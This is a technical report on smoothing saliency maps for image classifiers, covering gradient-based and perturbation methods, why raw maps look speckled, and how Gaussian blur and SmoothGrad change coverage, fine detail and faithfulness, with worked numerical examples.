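# Smoothing Saliency Maps: Coverage, Fine Detail and Faithfulness

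## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean to smooth one?

A saliency map is an array of numbers that score how much each pixel in an image contributed to a model's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "fireboat", the map for that label should give high scores to the pixels that pushed the classifier towards "fireboat" and scores near zero to pixels that made no difference. A pixel's score is called its attribution, and it is positive if the pixel raised the output and negative if the pixel lowered it. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" among the other names for a saliency map. Researchers use these maps to look for faults in models and training data, and some have shown them to doctors who grade retinal scans with a model's help.

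A saliency map often looks like a scatter of bright dots, and many people blur it before showing or scoring it. Smoothing a map recomputes each pixel's value from the values around it, so that neighboring pixels become more alike. The blurred map is easier to read and may bring out evidence that was too faint to see. It also loses edges and small spots, and it may no longer accurately reflect what the model did.

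### How the common methods produce a map

The simplest method uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified this by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. Because a color pixel has three channels, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient in each channel and kept the largest.

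Input times gradient multiplies each gradient value by the pixel's own value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A pixel with the value zero is therefore always dark in the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is stored as 0, the ball stays dark even when the classifier has recognized it.

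Both of these methods measure the slope at the image itself, and the slope can be zero where a pixel matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the variable accounts for the whole output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

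$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $i$ is one color channel of a pixel. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral to within 5%. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarser map. It carries the gradient back only as far as the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids, each responding to a different visual pattern. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. For VGG, a standard network of the time, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which fills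 in new pixels by blending the nearest known ones, can then enlarge the map to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the map locates a cat easily but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat", for which the stripes matter.

Other methods change the image and measure how the network's output responds, without using the network's internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses occlusion, which slides a patch across the image and treats a region as important if covering it lowers the classifier's score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) dims many regions at once with random masks, runs the model on each masked image, and averages the masks, weighting each by the score its image received. Apart from some details of how the masks are made, a pixel's attribution is then the model's mean output over the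 masks that keep that pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes.

### From scores to a heatmap

The output of each of these methods must still be turned into a picture. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows the remaining steps for one photograph. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, gave "fireboat" as its top label for the photograph, and the researchers computed Integrated Gradients for that label against a black baseline.

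Integrated Gradients gives a score to each of a pixel's three color channels, and these are usually summed into one attribution per pixel. A map can then show positive and negative attributions in different colors, leave out the negative ones, or use absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. The 2019 visualization paper warns against taking absolute values because maps from two very different networks can look alike without the signs. In the fireboat map, negative pixels were always next to positive ones, probably as two sides of the same edge, so the researchers considered them redundant.

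The scores are then converted to brightness values. The simplest method is linear scaling, which gives the largest attribution a brightness of 255, the top of the usual 8-bit scale, and every other attribution a proportional value. With this method, a few extreme pixels can leave other important pixels too dark to see. In the fireboat map, the brightest pixels that together hold 75% of the positive attribution differ by a factor of up to about 25, so the weakest of them has a brightness of about 10, which a viewer cannot tell from black. Clipping everything above the 99th percentile to one common value reduces the factor to 5 and raises that pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible. However, clipping also makes the top 1% of pixels look equally important.

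The last step is to color the map and overlay it on the photograph. The fireboat map shows positive attributions in green and negative ones in red, over a grayscale copy of the photograph so that the colors do not clash. An alternative is to draw only the outlines of the important regions, which leaves the photograph uncovered.

A filter is normally applied after the attributions are computed and before they are rescaled. Its exact position affects the resulting map. If two neighboring pixels have attributions of +3 and −3, averaging the signed values gives 0 and the pair disappears, whereas averaging the absolute values gives 3. Clipping before a blur also gives a different map from clipping after it, because the blur spreads an unclipped extreme pixel's full value over its neighbors.

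Wherever it comes in this sequence, the filter is a post-processing step, meaning that it works only on numbers the explanation method has already produced. It does not run the model again, so it cannot add information about the model. It can only make some of the existing information easier to see and some of it harder.

### The common filters

A Gaussian blur replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. The filter width σ is the standard deviation of that curve in pixels, and it sets how far the averaging reaches. Widths vary a lot. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tried several in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, including one that comes to a σ of about 32 pixels on images 448 pixels wide.

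A max filter replaces each value with the largest value in a small window around it. Morphological closing applies a max filter and then its opposite, a min filter, which fills small holes without making large shapes much bigger. Morphological opening runs the same pair in reverse order and removes small stray features. The filters differ most clearly on single pixels:

| Filter | One bright pixel on a dark background | One dark pixel inside a bright area |
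|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Becomes a faint, wider patch | Brightens, while its neighbors dim slightly |
| Max filter | Becomes a full-brightness block the size of the window | Disappears |
| Closing | Stays as it was | Disappears |
| Opening | Disappears | Stays as it was |

Which filter is suitable therefore depends on whether the isolated bright pixels are noise or evidence, and the map alone cannot settle that.

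### Coverage, fine detail and faithfulness

Coverage is the share of the important evidence that a viewer can see in the displayed map. The term comes from the 2019 visualization paper. Whole features, such as a water jet or a lesion, were the preferred unit, but the paper counts pixels because they are easier to analyze.

A larger highlighted area does not necessarily mean higher coverage. Suppose one bright spot holds 10% of a map's total attribution and the other 90% lies in pixels too dim to see. Blurring the spot into a disk 20 pixels across highlights about 300 pixels, but the viewer still sees the same 10% of the attribution. Coverage rises only if some of the other 90% also becomes visible.

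More coverage isn't always welcome either. Sundararajan and colleagues had ophthalmologists compare plain and clipped maps on 87 retinal images, and the doctors preferred the plain version about two to one. The plain maps missed important features more often, but the clipped ones more often highlighted features that the doctors considered irrelevant. The researchers concluded that they had probably clipped too much. But the model may have used some of the features that the doctors considered irrelevant, and the experiment could not show whether it had.

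Fine detail means the boundaries, thin structures and small spots in a map that are at or below the filter width in size. It therefore depends on the filter width, so a blood vessel 4 pixels wide is fine detail for a σ of 10 but not for a σ of 1.

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used, as opposed to what a person expects it to use. If a classifier recognizes cows partly by the grass they stand on, a faithful map highlights the grass. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that faithfulness usually trades off against ease of reading, since a fully faithful explanation of a deep network would describe the entire network. Smoothing favors ease of reading. The 2019 visualization paper warns that this may make a map less faithful, because a model could rely on a texture that looks like noise, and a filter that removes noise would then erase the explanation. The paper suggests a separate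 control for such filtering.

### Four places where smoothing can happen

People use the word "smoothing" for operations at four different points, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

The simplest kind of smoothing is to filter the finished map. Rao and colleagues, for example, applied a Gaussian blur to maps from Integrated Gradients and from input times gradient. Filtering takes almost no computing time and works on any map. What follows is about this kind of smoothing, with the other three as comparisons.

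One can also filter the gradient before computing the map. With input times gradient, this means blurring the gradient and then multiplying it by the sharp photograph. The product can look crisp because the photograph is sharp. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the input can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the input. It averages over slightly different images rather than over neighboring pixels, and it has to run the model again for every copy.

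Finally, smoothness can be built into the method. Grad-CAM maps are smooth because they are enlarged from a small grid. RISE maps are smooth because of the masks, which start as small random grids of zeros and ones and are enlarged to image size by bilinear interpolation. Petsiuk and colleagues chose this design because switching pixels off individually can make the model's output change erratically, and allows so many possible masks that a good estimate would need far more samples. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detection, calls RISE maps noise-free and more consistent with human explanation. But a map can agree with people without being faithful to the model, and Rao and colleagues found that RISE located the relevant part of an image poorly in their tests. They attribute this to the random masks, which give credit to irrelevant pixels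 that happen to share a mask with relevant ones.

### How researchers test a map

Researchers have no ground truth for a correct explanation, so they rely on indirect tests, commonly of three kinds. Localization tests measure whether the high scores fall on the object, for example by the share of positive attribution inside the correct cell of a grid of images, or by whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box. Pixel removal and insertion tests follow the order of attribution, either deleting pixels from the image or adding them to a blank or blurred canvas, and track how quickly the model's confidence falls or rises. Removal with retraining deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images and trains a new model on what is left, so that a drop in accuracy reflects lost information and not just the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

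## Why does a pixel-level map look like scattered dots?

A pixel-level map looks like scattered dots for two reasons. A few pixels have far larger attributions than all the others, so displaying the scores as an ordinary image shows only those few. Attributions also change abruptly from one pixel to the next, so the visible pixels rarely join up into shapes. These abrupt changes come from the network rather than the display, and researchers disagree about whether they are noise.

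### A few pixels take most of the brightness

In the fireboat map, the 500 pixels with the largest attributions account for only 7.7% of the total. When Sundararajan and colleagues drew only those pixels, the picture looked much like the ordinary, linearly scaled map, so a viewer of the ordinary map sees little more than that 7.7%. The ordinary map shows the water jets on the left of the photograph but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat.

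The rest of the attribution is spread across many faint pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues counted them across 63 images and three methods: Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. A viewer would need to see about 150,000 of the roughly one million pixels in a 1024 by 1024 image, or about 15%, to get 80% of the attribution. Linear scaling showed about 0.05% of the pixels. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few values are very large but the many small ones still add up to most of the total.

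Linear scaling hides most of this tail, because any pixel whose attribution is below about 0.2% of the largest rounds to black. If the largest attribution were ten times larger, every other pixel would be ten times darker, even with its own attribution unchanged.

The heavy tail explains why so few pixels are visible, but not why they are scattered. If the brightest 500 pixels were all next to each other, they would form a solid patch about 22 pixels across.

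### Downsampling leaves a checkerboard

A convolutional network shrinks its grid of values several times between the image and the class score. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, goes through these steps in reverse, spreading values from a smaller grid over a larger one each time. Two common ways of shrinking the grid make this spreading uneven.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, often 2 by 2, so that value's position receives the whole gradient and the other three receive zero, even if their values are only slightly smaller. Average-pooling replaces the window with its mean, so each position receives a quarter of the gradient. If a gradient of 8 arrives at the window, max-pooling turns it into 8, 0, 0, 0 and average-pooling turns it into 2, 2, 2, 2.

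Striding means moving a convolution's filter more than one position at a time. If a filter 3 positions wide moves 2 at a time, neighboring placements overlap by one position, so every second position falls under two placements and the rest fall under one. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some positions receive gradient from four placements and others from only one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this effect in networks that generate images, which use the same operation to enlarge a small grid. It also points out that the effect occurs whenever a convolutional network computes gradients. Several such layers in a row can produce patterns at several scales.

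Odena and colleagues also saw the effect of striding directly. An image generator often learns from the gradients of a second network that evaluates its pictures. When the first layer of this second network had a stride of 2, the generated pictures had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. The pattern was very mild when that layer used an ordinary convolution instead. They attributed a second, less regular pattern to max-pooling, but did not test this.

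*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) measured the spatial frequencies in saliency maps, meaning how quickly values change from pixel to pixel, and averaged the results over 1,000 images. White-box methods, which use the network's gradients, produced maps with more high-frequency content than black-box methods, which use only the network's outputs. Grad-CAM, which carries the gradient back only part of the way, fell in between. This comparison alone does not show that the high frequencies are wrong, because black-box maps are smooth by design. Occlusion, for instance, cannot give two neighboring pixels very different scores if it always covers them together.

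The more informative tests tracked the gradient backward through ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. The gradient had no strong high-frequency pattern near the output. A checkerboard appeared after it crossed the first downsampling step, and more high-frequency content built up closer to the image. An untrained ResNet50 with random weights showed much the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on what the network has learned. The checkerboard was much weaker in a version of ResNet50 with average-pooling.

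That last comparison does not isolate max-pooling, because Muzellec and colleagues also replaced the network's strided convolutions with average-pooling. Some high-frequency content remained after the change, and they thought striding might be the cause. Their results for VGG16, an older and simpler network, are easier to interpret. Max-pooling added high-frequency content to the gradient, while average-pooling reduced it below the level found after ordinary convolutions. Max-pooling added less with a stride of 1, where the window moves one position at a time, than with a stride of 2, but raising the stride from 2 to 4 made no clear difference. Both keeping only the largest value in each window and skipping positions seem to contribute.

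### Edges, unstable gradients and irrelevant features

Edges can make the gradient change abruptly even without pooling. A filter that detects a vertical edge has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so its response grows when the first side gets brighter and the second gets darker. The gradient's sign can therefore flip from one pixel to the next across the edge. This probably produced the paired positive and negative pixels in the fireboat map. Sundararajan and colleagues occasionally saw an entire feature with negative attribution, meaning that it counted against the label. They therefore recommend showing experts both signs at first, and hiding the negative ones only if they turn out to be redundant.

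ReLUs also cause abrupt changes in the gradient. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the gradient flows only through ReLUs whose inputs are positive. A small change to the image can change the sign of some ReLU inputs, which makes the gradient jump.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how these jumps build up with depth. They took networks with random weights, one input and one output, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one value to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

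Their theorem gives the rate. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network on which every switch is on. For a typical pair of inputs, half of the switches in each layer are on for either input and a quarter are on for both. A path that is open for the first input therefore has a one in two chance, at each layer, of staying open for the second. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

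$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

which is already about 0.001 at 10 layers. Residual networks, such as ResNet50, also have connections that skip over layers. With the usual normalization, their correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so their gradients keep much more structure.

This result does not quite explain noisy maps, though it is often cited for that. It holds for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. It also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas a saliency map shows the gradient for neighboring pixels at a single input.

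Smilkov and colleagues used a trained classifier, which is closer to the case of a saliency map. They gradually added random noise to a photograph, too little for a person to notice, and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The classifier gave the correct label throughout, but the pixel's gradient varied widely relative to the largest gradient in the map. If every pixel's gradient varies like this, and neighboring pixels do not vary together, the map for any one image will be speckled. They offered this explanation of the dots as a conjecture, and it remains plausible but unproven.

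In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the maps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. If a patch of background activates some ReLUs in every layer, the gradient there is not zero, even if the patch hardly affects the decision. They also observed that small gradients in irrelevant regions grew as the backward pass multiplied them layer after layer. At the image, these gradients could be as large as those on the object, so a threshold on the finished map could not separate the two. Kim and colleagues therefore applied a threshold at every layer.

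One experiment tested whether maps highlight useless pixels by replacing the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 by 10 block of random values. The block carried no information about the label, and a network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the original images. Its gradient maps still had non-zero values in the block.

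Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful, though they added that not all noise has to come from irrelevant features. Their conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A non-zero gradient in the block means the network's output would change slightly if those pixels changed. The map was therefore correct about the network, even though the pixels were useless for the task.

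### What differs in vision transformers

Much of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch's pixels by a table of learned weights to produce a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then mix the tokens in proportions that depend on the image. Standard vision transformers have no max-pooling, and Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering the gradient helped less in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compared plain gradient maps for networks trained on ImageNet and found that the average spatial frequency was about 16% lower for a vision transformer than for ResNet50.

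Transformer maps, however, have their own patterns. Every patch goes through the same table of weights, so if the weights for the top left pixel are large, that pixel tends to be bright in every patch. This creates a grid that repeats every 16 pixels. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) trace such grids to the patch step and to attention, and note that they change little from image to image, which makes them of little use for explaining any one prediction.

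*DAVE* also describes a second source of instability. A transformer layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $L(X)$ that itself depends on the input, so by the product rule its derivative has two parts:

$$\text{derivative} = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{what the layer did}} + \underbrace{(\text{change in } L)\,X}_{\text{how the layer would change}}$$

The second part can be much larger than the first. Suppose a layer multiplies a number $x$ by $1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The multiplier stays within 1% of 1, but near $x = 1$ the slope of the output swings between about −9 and 11. Wróbel and colleagues drop the second part because they want to explain what the model did with this image, not how it would react to a tiny change. To suppress the grid, they then compute maps for slightly shifted and rotated copies of the image, realign the maps and average them.

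The pattern varies with the type of transformer. Swin restricts attention to small windows of the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports a fine texture in Swin's gradient maps that lines up with these windows, based on visual inspection rather than measurement.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) examines a larger-scale problem, in which whole patches of background receive high scores although they have nothing to do with the object. It proposes that training only on whole-image labels does not require a model to keep information about the object in the right place, and that the model spreads this information into background patches early in training. If so, a bright background patch may reflect information the model really stores there. Either way, a blur of a few pixels would not remove the patch.

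### Is the scatter noise or model behavior?

Smilkov and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or might reflect meaningless variation in the gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how the pixels of a training image influence a prediction, still treats the question as open.

The gradient is exact, so even a checkerboard pattern is a real property of the function that the network computes. The disagreement is about whether sensitivity to a tiny change in a single pixel helps explain why the network assigned its label.

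The untrained ResNet50 is the best evidence that the dots often do not mark evidence for a class. A network with random weights has learned nothing about fireboats or cats, so its checkerboard pattern cannot mark evidence for either. The trained network has a similar pattern, so at least part of its scatter probably comes from the architecture rather than the photograph.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the high frequencies help to predict what the network does. For a small change $\varepsilon$ to the image, the gradient predicts the new output as

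$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

They removed more and more of the high frequencies from the gradient and compared its predictions with the network's real outputs. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient, and well below the error for a gradient of zeros or one with its pixels shuffled. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative, but this is too broad because the result depends on which image changes they tested. If a change consists only of the frequencies that the filter removed, the filtered gradient will always predict no effect, even if the network's output changes.

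Mehrpanah and colleagues argue instead that a grainy map reflects how ReLU networks behave, since these networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. To test the link between sharp transitions and grainy maps, they trained convolutional networks that were identical except for the ReLU, whose sharp corner they rounded off to different degrees. They then computed plain gradient maps, with no filter, ranked the pixels so that a few extreme values could not decide the result, and measured the average spatial frequency. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the average was 0.390 for the ordinary ReLU and 0.202 for a rounded one. The trend was the same on all the datasets they tried, across ten training runs for each.

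This is good evidence that the scatter depends on the function the network computes, since the maps were all made the same way. It does not show that the networks' predictions depended on individual pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite earlier work for that claim and did not test it. They also found that network depth had little effect on the amount of high-frequency content in the maps, which makes shattered gradients less likely to be the main cause in trained networks.

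The two sets of experiments are compatible. Muzellec and colleagues trace the high frequencies to pooling and striding, and Mehrpanah and colleagues trace them to the ReLU, all of which are part of the network's design. The two groups differ on whether an explanation should include such effects. A checkerboard that also appears in an untrained network is noise to someone who wants to know which part of the photograph led to "fireboat". But the raw gradient, including its dots, is necessary for finding out whether changing a few pixels could alter the output.

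### What this means for filtering

If the scatter is noise from downsampling, a blur is a reasonable repair. Max-pooling turns a gradient of 8 into 8, 0, 0, 0, and averaging over the window gives 2, 2, 2, 2, the same as average-pooling would have given. The filter width has to suit the network, because several downsampling steps in a row leave patterns at several scales. Muzellec and colleagues therefore tune their own filter, FORGrad, separately for each network and explanation method. Blurring loses more detail with a vision transformer, because a blur wide enough to remove a grid that repeats every 16 pixels also removes most detail smaller than a patch.

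A blur helps less with the irrelevant features that Kim and colleagues describe. If the map uses absolute values, a blur turns the dots in an irrelevant region into an even haze. If it uses signed values, some of the dots would cancel out, but so would the two sides of a real edge.

If the scatter reflects the model's behavior, a filtered map describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this difference the "explanation gap". The filtered map may still show correctly which region mattered, but it can hide the output's sensitivity to a few isolated pixels.

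A single map can contain both kinds of scatter, and blurring weakens both because it reduces rapid changes whatever their cause. A thin cable that the network used therefore fades along with the checkerboard around it.

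## What does a Gaussian blur do to the numbers in a map?

A Gaussian blur weakens each pattern in a map by an amount that depends on how often the pattern repeats and on the filter width σ. The total of the scores stays nearly the same, but small bright spots fade while large, even areas keep their values. If $M(x, y)$ is the score of a pixel, the blurred score is

$$\tilde{M}(x,y)=\sum_{u,v}G_\sigma(u,v)\,M(x-u,\,y-v),\qquad G_\sigma(u,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

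Here $u$ and $v$ are horizontal and vertical distances in pixels, and $G_\sigma$ is the weight at that distance. At a distance of 3σ the weight is about 1% of the central weight, so software usually ignores everything further away. With σ = 4, each new value is calculated from a window about 25 pixels wide. Software also divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) shows that weights calculated at whole pixels match the ideal continuous blur well when σ is above about 1 pixel, but poorly when σ is much smaller.

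### Which patterns survive

Suppose the scores in a map rise and fall in a regular wave that completes $f$ cycles per pixel. A blur leaves the wave's shape and position alone and multiplies its height by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

This factor is the blur's frequency response. It equals one half at $f \approx 0.187/\sigma$, so a wave loses half its height when it repeats about every 5.3σ pixels. For σ = 4, that is every 21 pixels. The table gives the share of the height that remains for two filter widths:

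| Pattern repeats every | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 4 pixels | 29% | practically 0 |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 0.7% |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 29% |
| 32 pixels | 98% | 73% |
| 64 pixels | over 99% | 93% |

A σ of 1 therefore removes a checkerboard that repeats every 2 pixels and has little effect on patterns wider than 8 pixels. Reducing the 16-pixel grid in a vision transformer's map to 5% of its height requires a σ of about 6.2, which also more than halves the height of any pattern that repeats every 32 pixels.

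Two blurs in a row act like a single wider one, because their squared widths add up. If a plotting tool has already blurred a map with σ = 3 and someone blurs it again with σ = 4, the result is the same as one blur with σ = 5.

### The total stays, but single scores change their meaning

The blur leaves a constant map unchanged, because such a map has a frequency of zero, where the response is exactly 1. The blur also preserves the total of an uneven map, because it spreads each pixel's score using weights that add up to 1.

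The exception is at the borders of the image, where part of a pixel's score can spread outside the map. If the software treats the area outside as zero, then with σ = 4 a pixel on the edge loses about 45% of its score and a pixel in a corner about 70%. Mirroring the map at its edges preserves the total score. Repeating the outermost pixels outward counts each edge pixel slightly more than twice. These differences matter when an object touches the border of the photograph.

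If the blur preserves the sum of the scores, the attributions from Integrated Gradients still add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. But a pixel's score no longer gives that pixel's contribution. With a black baseline, for instance, a black pixel has an attribution of exactly zero. After the blur, it has a share of its neighbors' scores, so a black gap between two important regions can appear important too.

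In a plain gradient map with its signs intact, each pixel's value is the rate at which the class score changes as that pixel alone gets brighter. After a Gaussian blur, the value is exactly the rate at which the class score changes as the whole neighborhood gets brighter together, with the center pixel brightening most.

As σ grows, a Gaussian blur can only lower the peaks in a map and raise its low points. Lindeberg explains the blur as diffusion, like heat spreading through a metal plate, so a value falls where its surroundings are lower and rises where they are higher. The drop in the highest peak isn't visible in the finished heatmap, because linear scaling sets the new highest value to a brightness of 255.

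### A worked example with σ = 4

A map might be zero everywhere except in a block of 60 by 60 pixels, where the central pixel scores 25 and every other pixel scores 1. Linear scaling gives the central pixel a brightness of 255 and the rest of the block about 10, which looks black. The viewer sees a single dot that holds 0.7% of the map's total score.

After a Gaussian blur, a single pixel keeps $1/(2\pi\sigma^2)$ of its height, about 1% for σ = 4. The central pixel stood 24 above its surroundings and now stands 0.24 above them, at 1.24. The ones stay at 1, except near the edges of the block, where zeros from outside mix in. After rescaling, the ones have a brightness of about 206, so the viewer sees the entire block with a slightly brighter center.

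This large gain in coverage comes entirely from flattening one pixel. Nothing of value is lost if the 25 was an artifact of max-pooling, but if the network really was 25 times as sensitive to that pixel as to its neighbors, the blurred map hides the most important feature of the original.

What happens to a larger spot depends on its size relative to σ. For a disk of even brightness with radius $r$, the center keeps the share

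$$1-e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

of its height, which is the combined weight of all positions within $r$ of the center. Suppose a map contains a small spot of radius 2 and height 4, and a disk of radius 20 and height 1. In the raw map the spot is four times as bright as the disk. At σ = 4 its center keeps 12% of its height and falls to 0.47, while the center of the disk stays at almost exactly 1. The spot is now less than half as bright as the disk, and a test that deletes pixels in order of attribution would start with the disk instead of the spot. To stay level with the disk, the spot would have needed a height of about 8.5.

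The blur turns sharp edges into ramps. Each ramp rises from 10% to 90% of its full height over 2.56σ, or about 10 pixels here. Two equally bright points merge into a single peak if they are 2σ (8 pixels) or less apart.

### Positive and negative scores cancel

The order of blurring and taking absolute values matters most where positive and negative pixels lie side by side, as they often do along edges. Suppose two adjacent pixels have scores of +1 and −1, again with σ = 4. If the software takes absolute values first, both scores become +1, and the blur merges them into a single spot with a peak of about 0.020. If it blurs first, the positive and negative spots overlap almost completely and nearly cancel. Taking absolute values then leaves two faint patches, one on each side of the pair. Their peak is about 0.0015, which is 13 times lower, and lies about 4 pixels from the original pair.

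The ratio is the same for a long edge with a line of +1 next to a line of −1, and it grows in proportion to σ, reaching about 26 at σ = 8. Dropping negative scores, as many heatmaps do, causes a smaller difference of the same kind. For the single pair, the peak is almost 7 times lower if the blur comes first.

Cancellation is useful where the signs are random. In a region of unrelated +1s and −1s, a blur with σ = 4 reduces the typical score to about 0.07, so the region goes almost dark. Taking absolute values first makes every score in the region 1, and the blur then has no effect. The order of the steps can therefore change scores by more than a factor of ten, so a description of a blurred map is incomplete if it gives σ but not the order.

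### SmoothGrad averages over images instead of pixels

SmoothGrad is often mentioned together with blurring, since it too produces smoother maps by means of a Gaussian. It averages the gradient maps $M$ of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\tau^2)$$

Here $x$ is the whole image and τ is the noise level, in units of pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues call the noise level σ, but this report uses τ to distinguish it from the filter width, which is in pixels. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, which is about 25 to 50 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. They judged this by looking at maps, since they had no accepted way to measure a map's quality.

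SmoothGrad smooths the model's function and does not average neighboring pixels in the map. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that, with enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different model, whose output at any image is the original model's average output over noisy versions of that image.

For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, this averaging happens in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each channel of each pixel. Wang and colleagues note that it reduces to an ordinary Gaussian blur if the input has only two dimensions. One could then draw the model's output for every possible input as a picture. SmoothGrad would blur that picture but not the saliency map, which would have only two numbers.

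A linear model's output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so its gradient is the same list of weights for every image. SmoothGrad therefore returns exactly those weights, however much noise it adds. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, SmoothGrad preserves the pattern, but a spatial blur erases it.

The opposite case is the layer that multiplies a number $x$ by $1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, whose slope near $x = 1$ swings between about −9 and 11. Averaging over noise with τ = 0.01 brings the slope to almost exactly 1, which fairly describes what the layer does. A spatial blur could only mix one erratic slope with those of neighboring pixels.

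| | Gaussian blur | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over | neighboring pixels of one map | maps of many noisy images |
| Unit of the width | pixels | pixel value |
| Extra runs of the model | none | one per noisy image, often 50 |
| Map of a linear model | loses fine detail | stays the same |

SmoothGrad should therefore do little to reduce patterns that stay in the same place when the image changes slightly. This fits what Wróbel and colleagues found in visual comparisons on several vision transformers, where the patch grid was still visible in SmoothGrad maps. Their own method uses shifts of up to 22 pixels, more than one 16-pixel patch, so after realignment the grid lands in a different place each time and averages out.

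SmoothGrad makes maps more stable from one image to the next. Wang and colleagues prove that the distance between the maps of two images is at most $2F/\tau^2$ times the distance between the images, where $F$ is the largest absolute value the output can take and $\tau$ is the noise level. Doubling the noise level cuts this limit to a quarter. They also tested SmoothGrad against attacks that alter an image slightly to change its map, and it was more robust than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on most of their measures. A spatial blur has no comparable guarantee, because it starts from whatever raw map the model gives for one image.

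The added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example darker than black, so some gradients are computed on inputs the model would never receive. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error inherent noise and reports a proportion as high as 12.6%. It defines this noise by the probability that a sample falls outside the valid range, so the figure does not measure how much visible speckle the invalid samples cause.

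*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the model's weights, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the weights and the image.

### Two kinds of frequency

A spatial blur and SmoothGrad are both low-pass filters, but they act on different frequencies. For a blur, frequency is how quickly the scores change from one pixel to the next. For SmoothGrad, it is how quickly the model's output changes as a pixel's value changes. This second frequency is high if the output rises and falls several times while one pixel goes from black to white.

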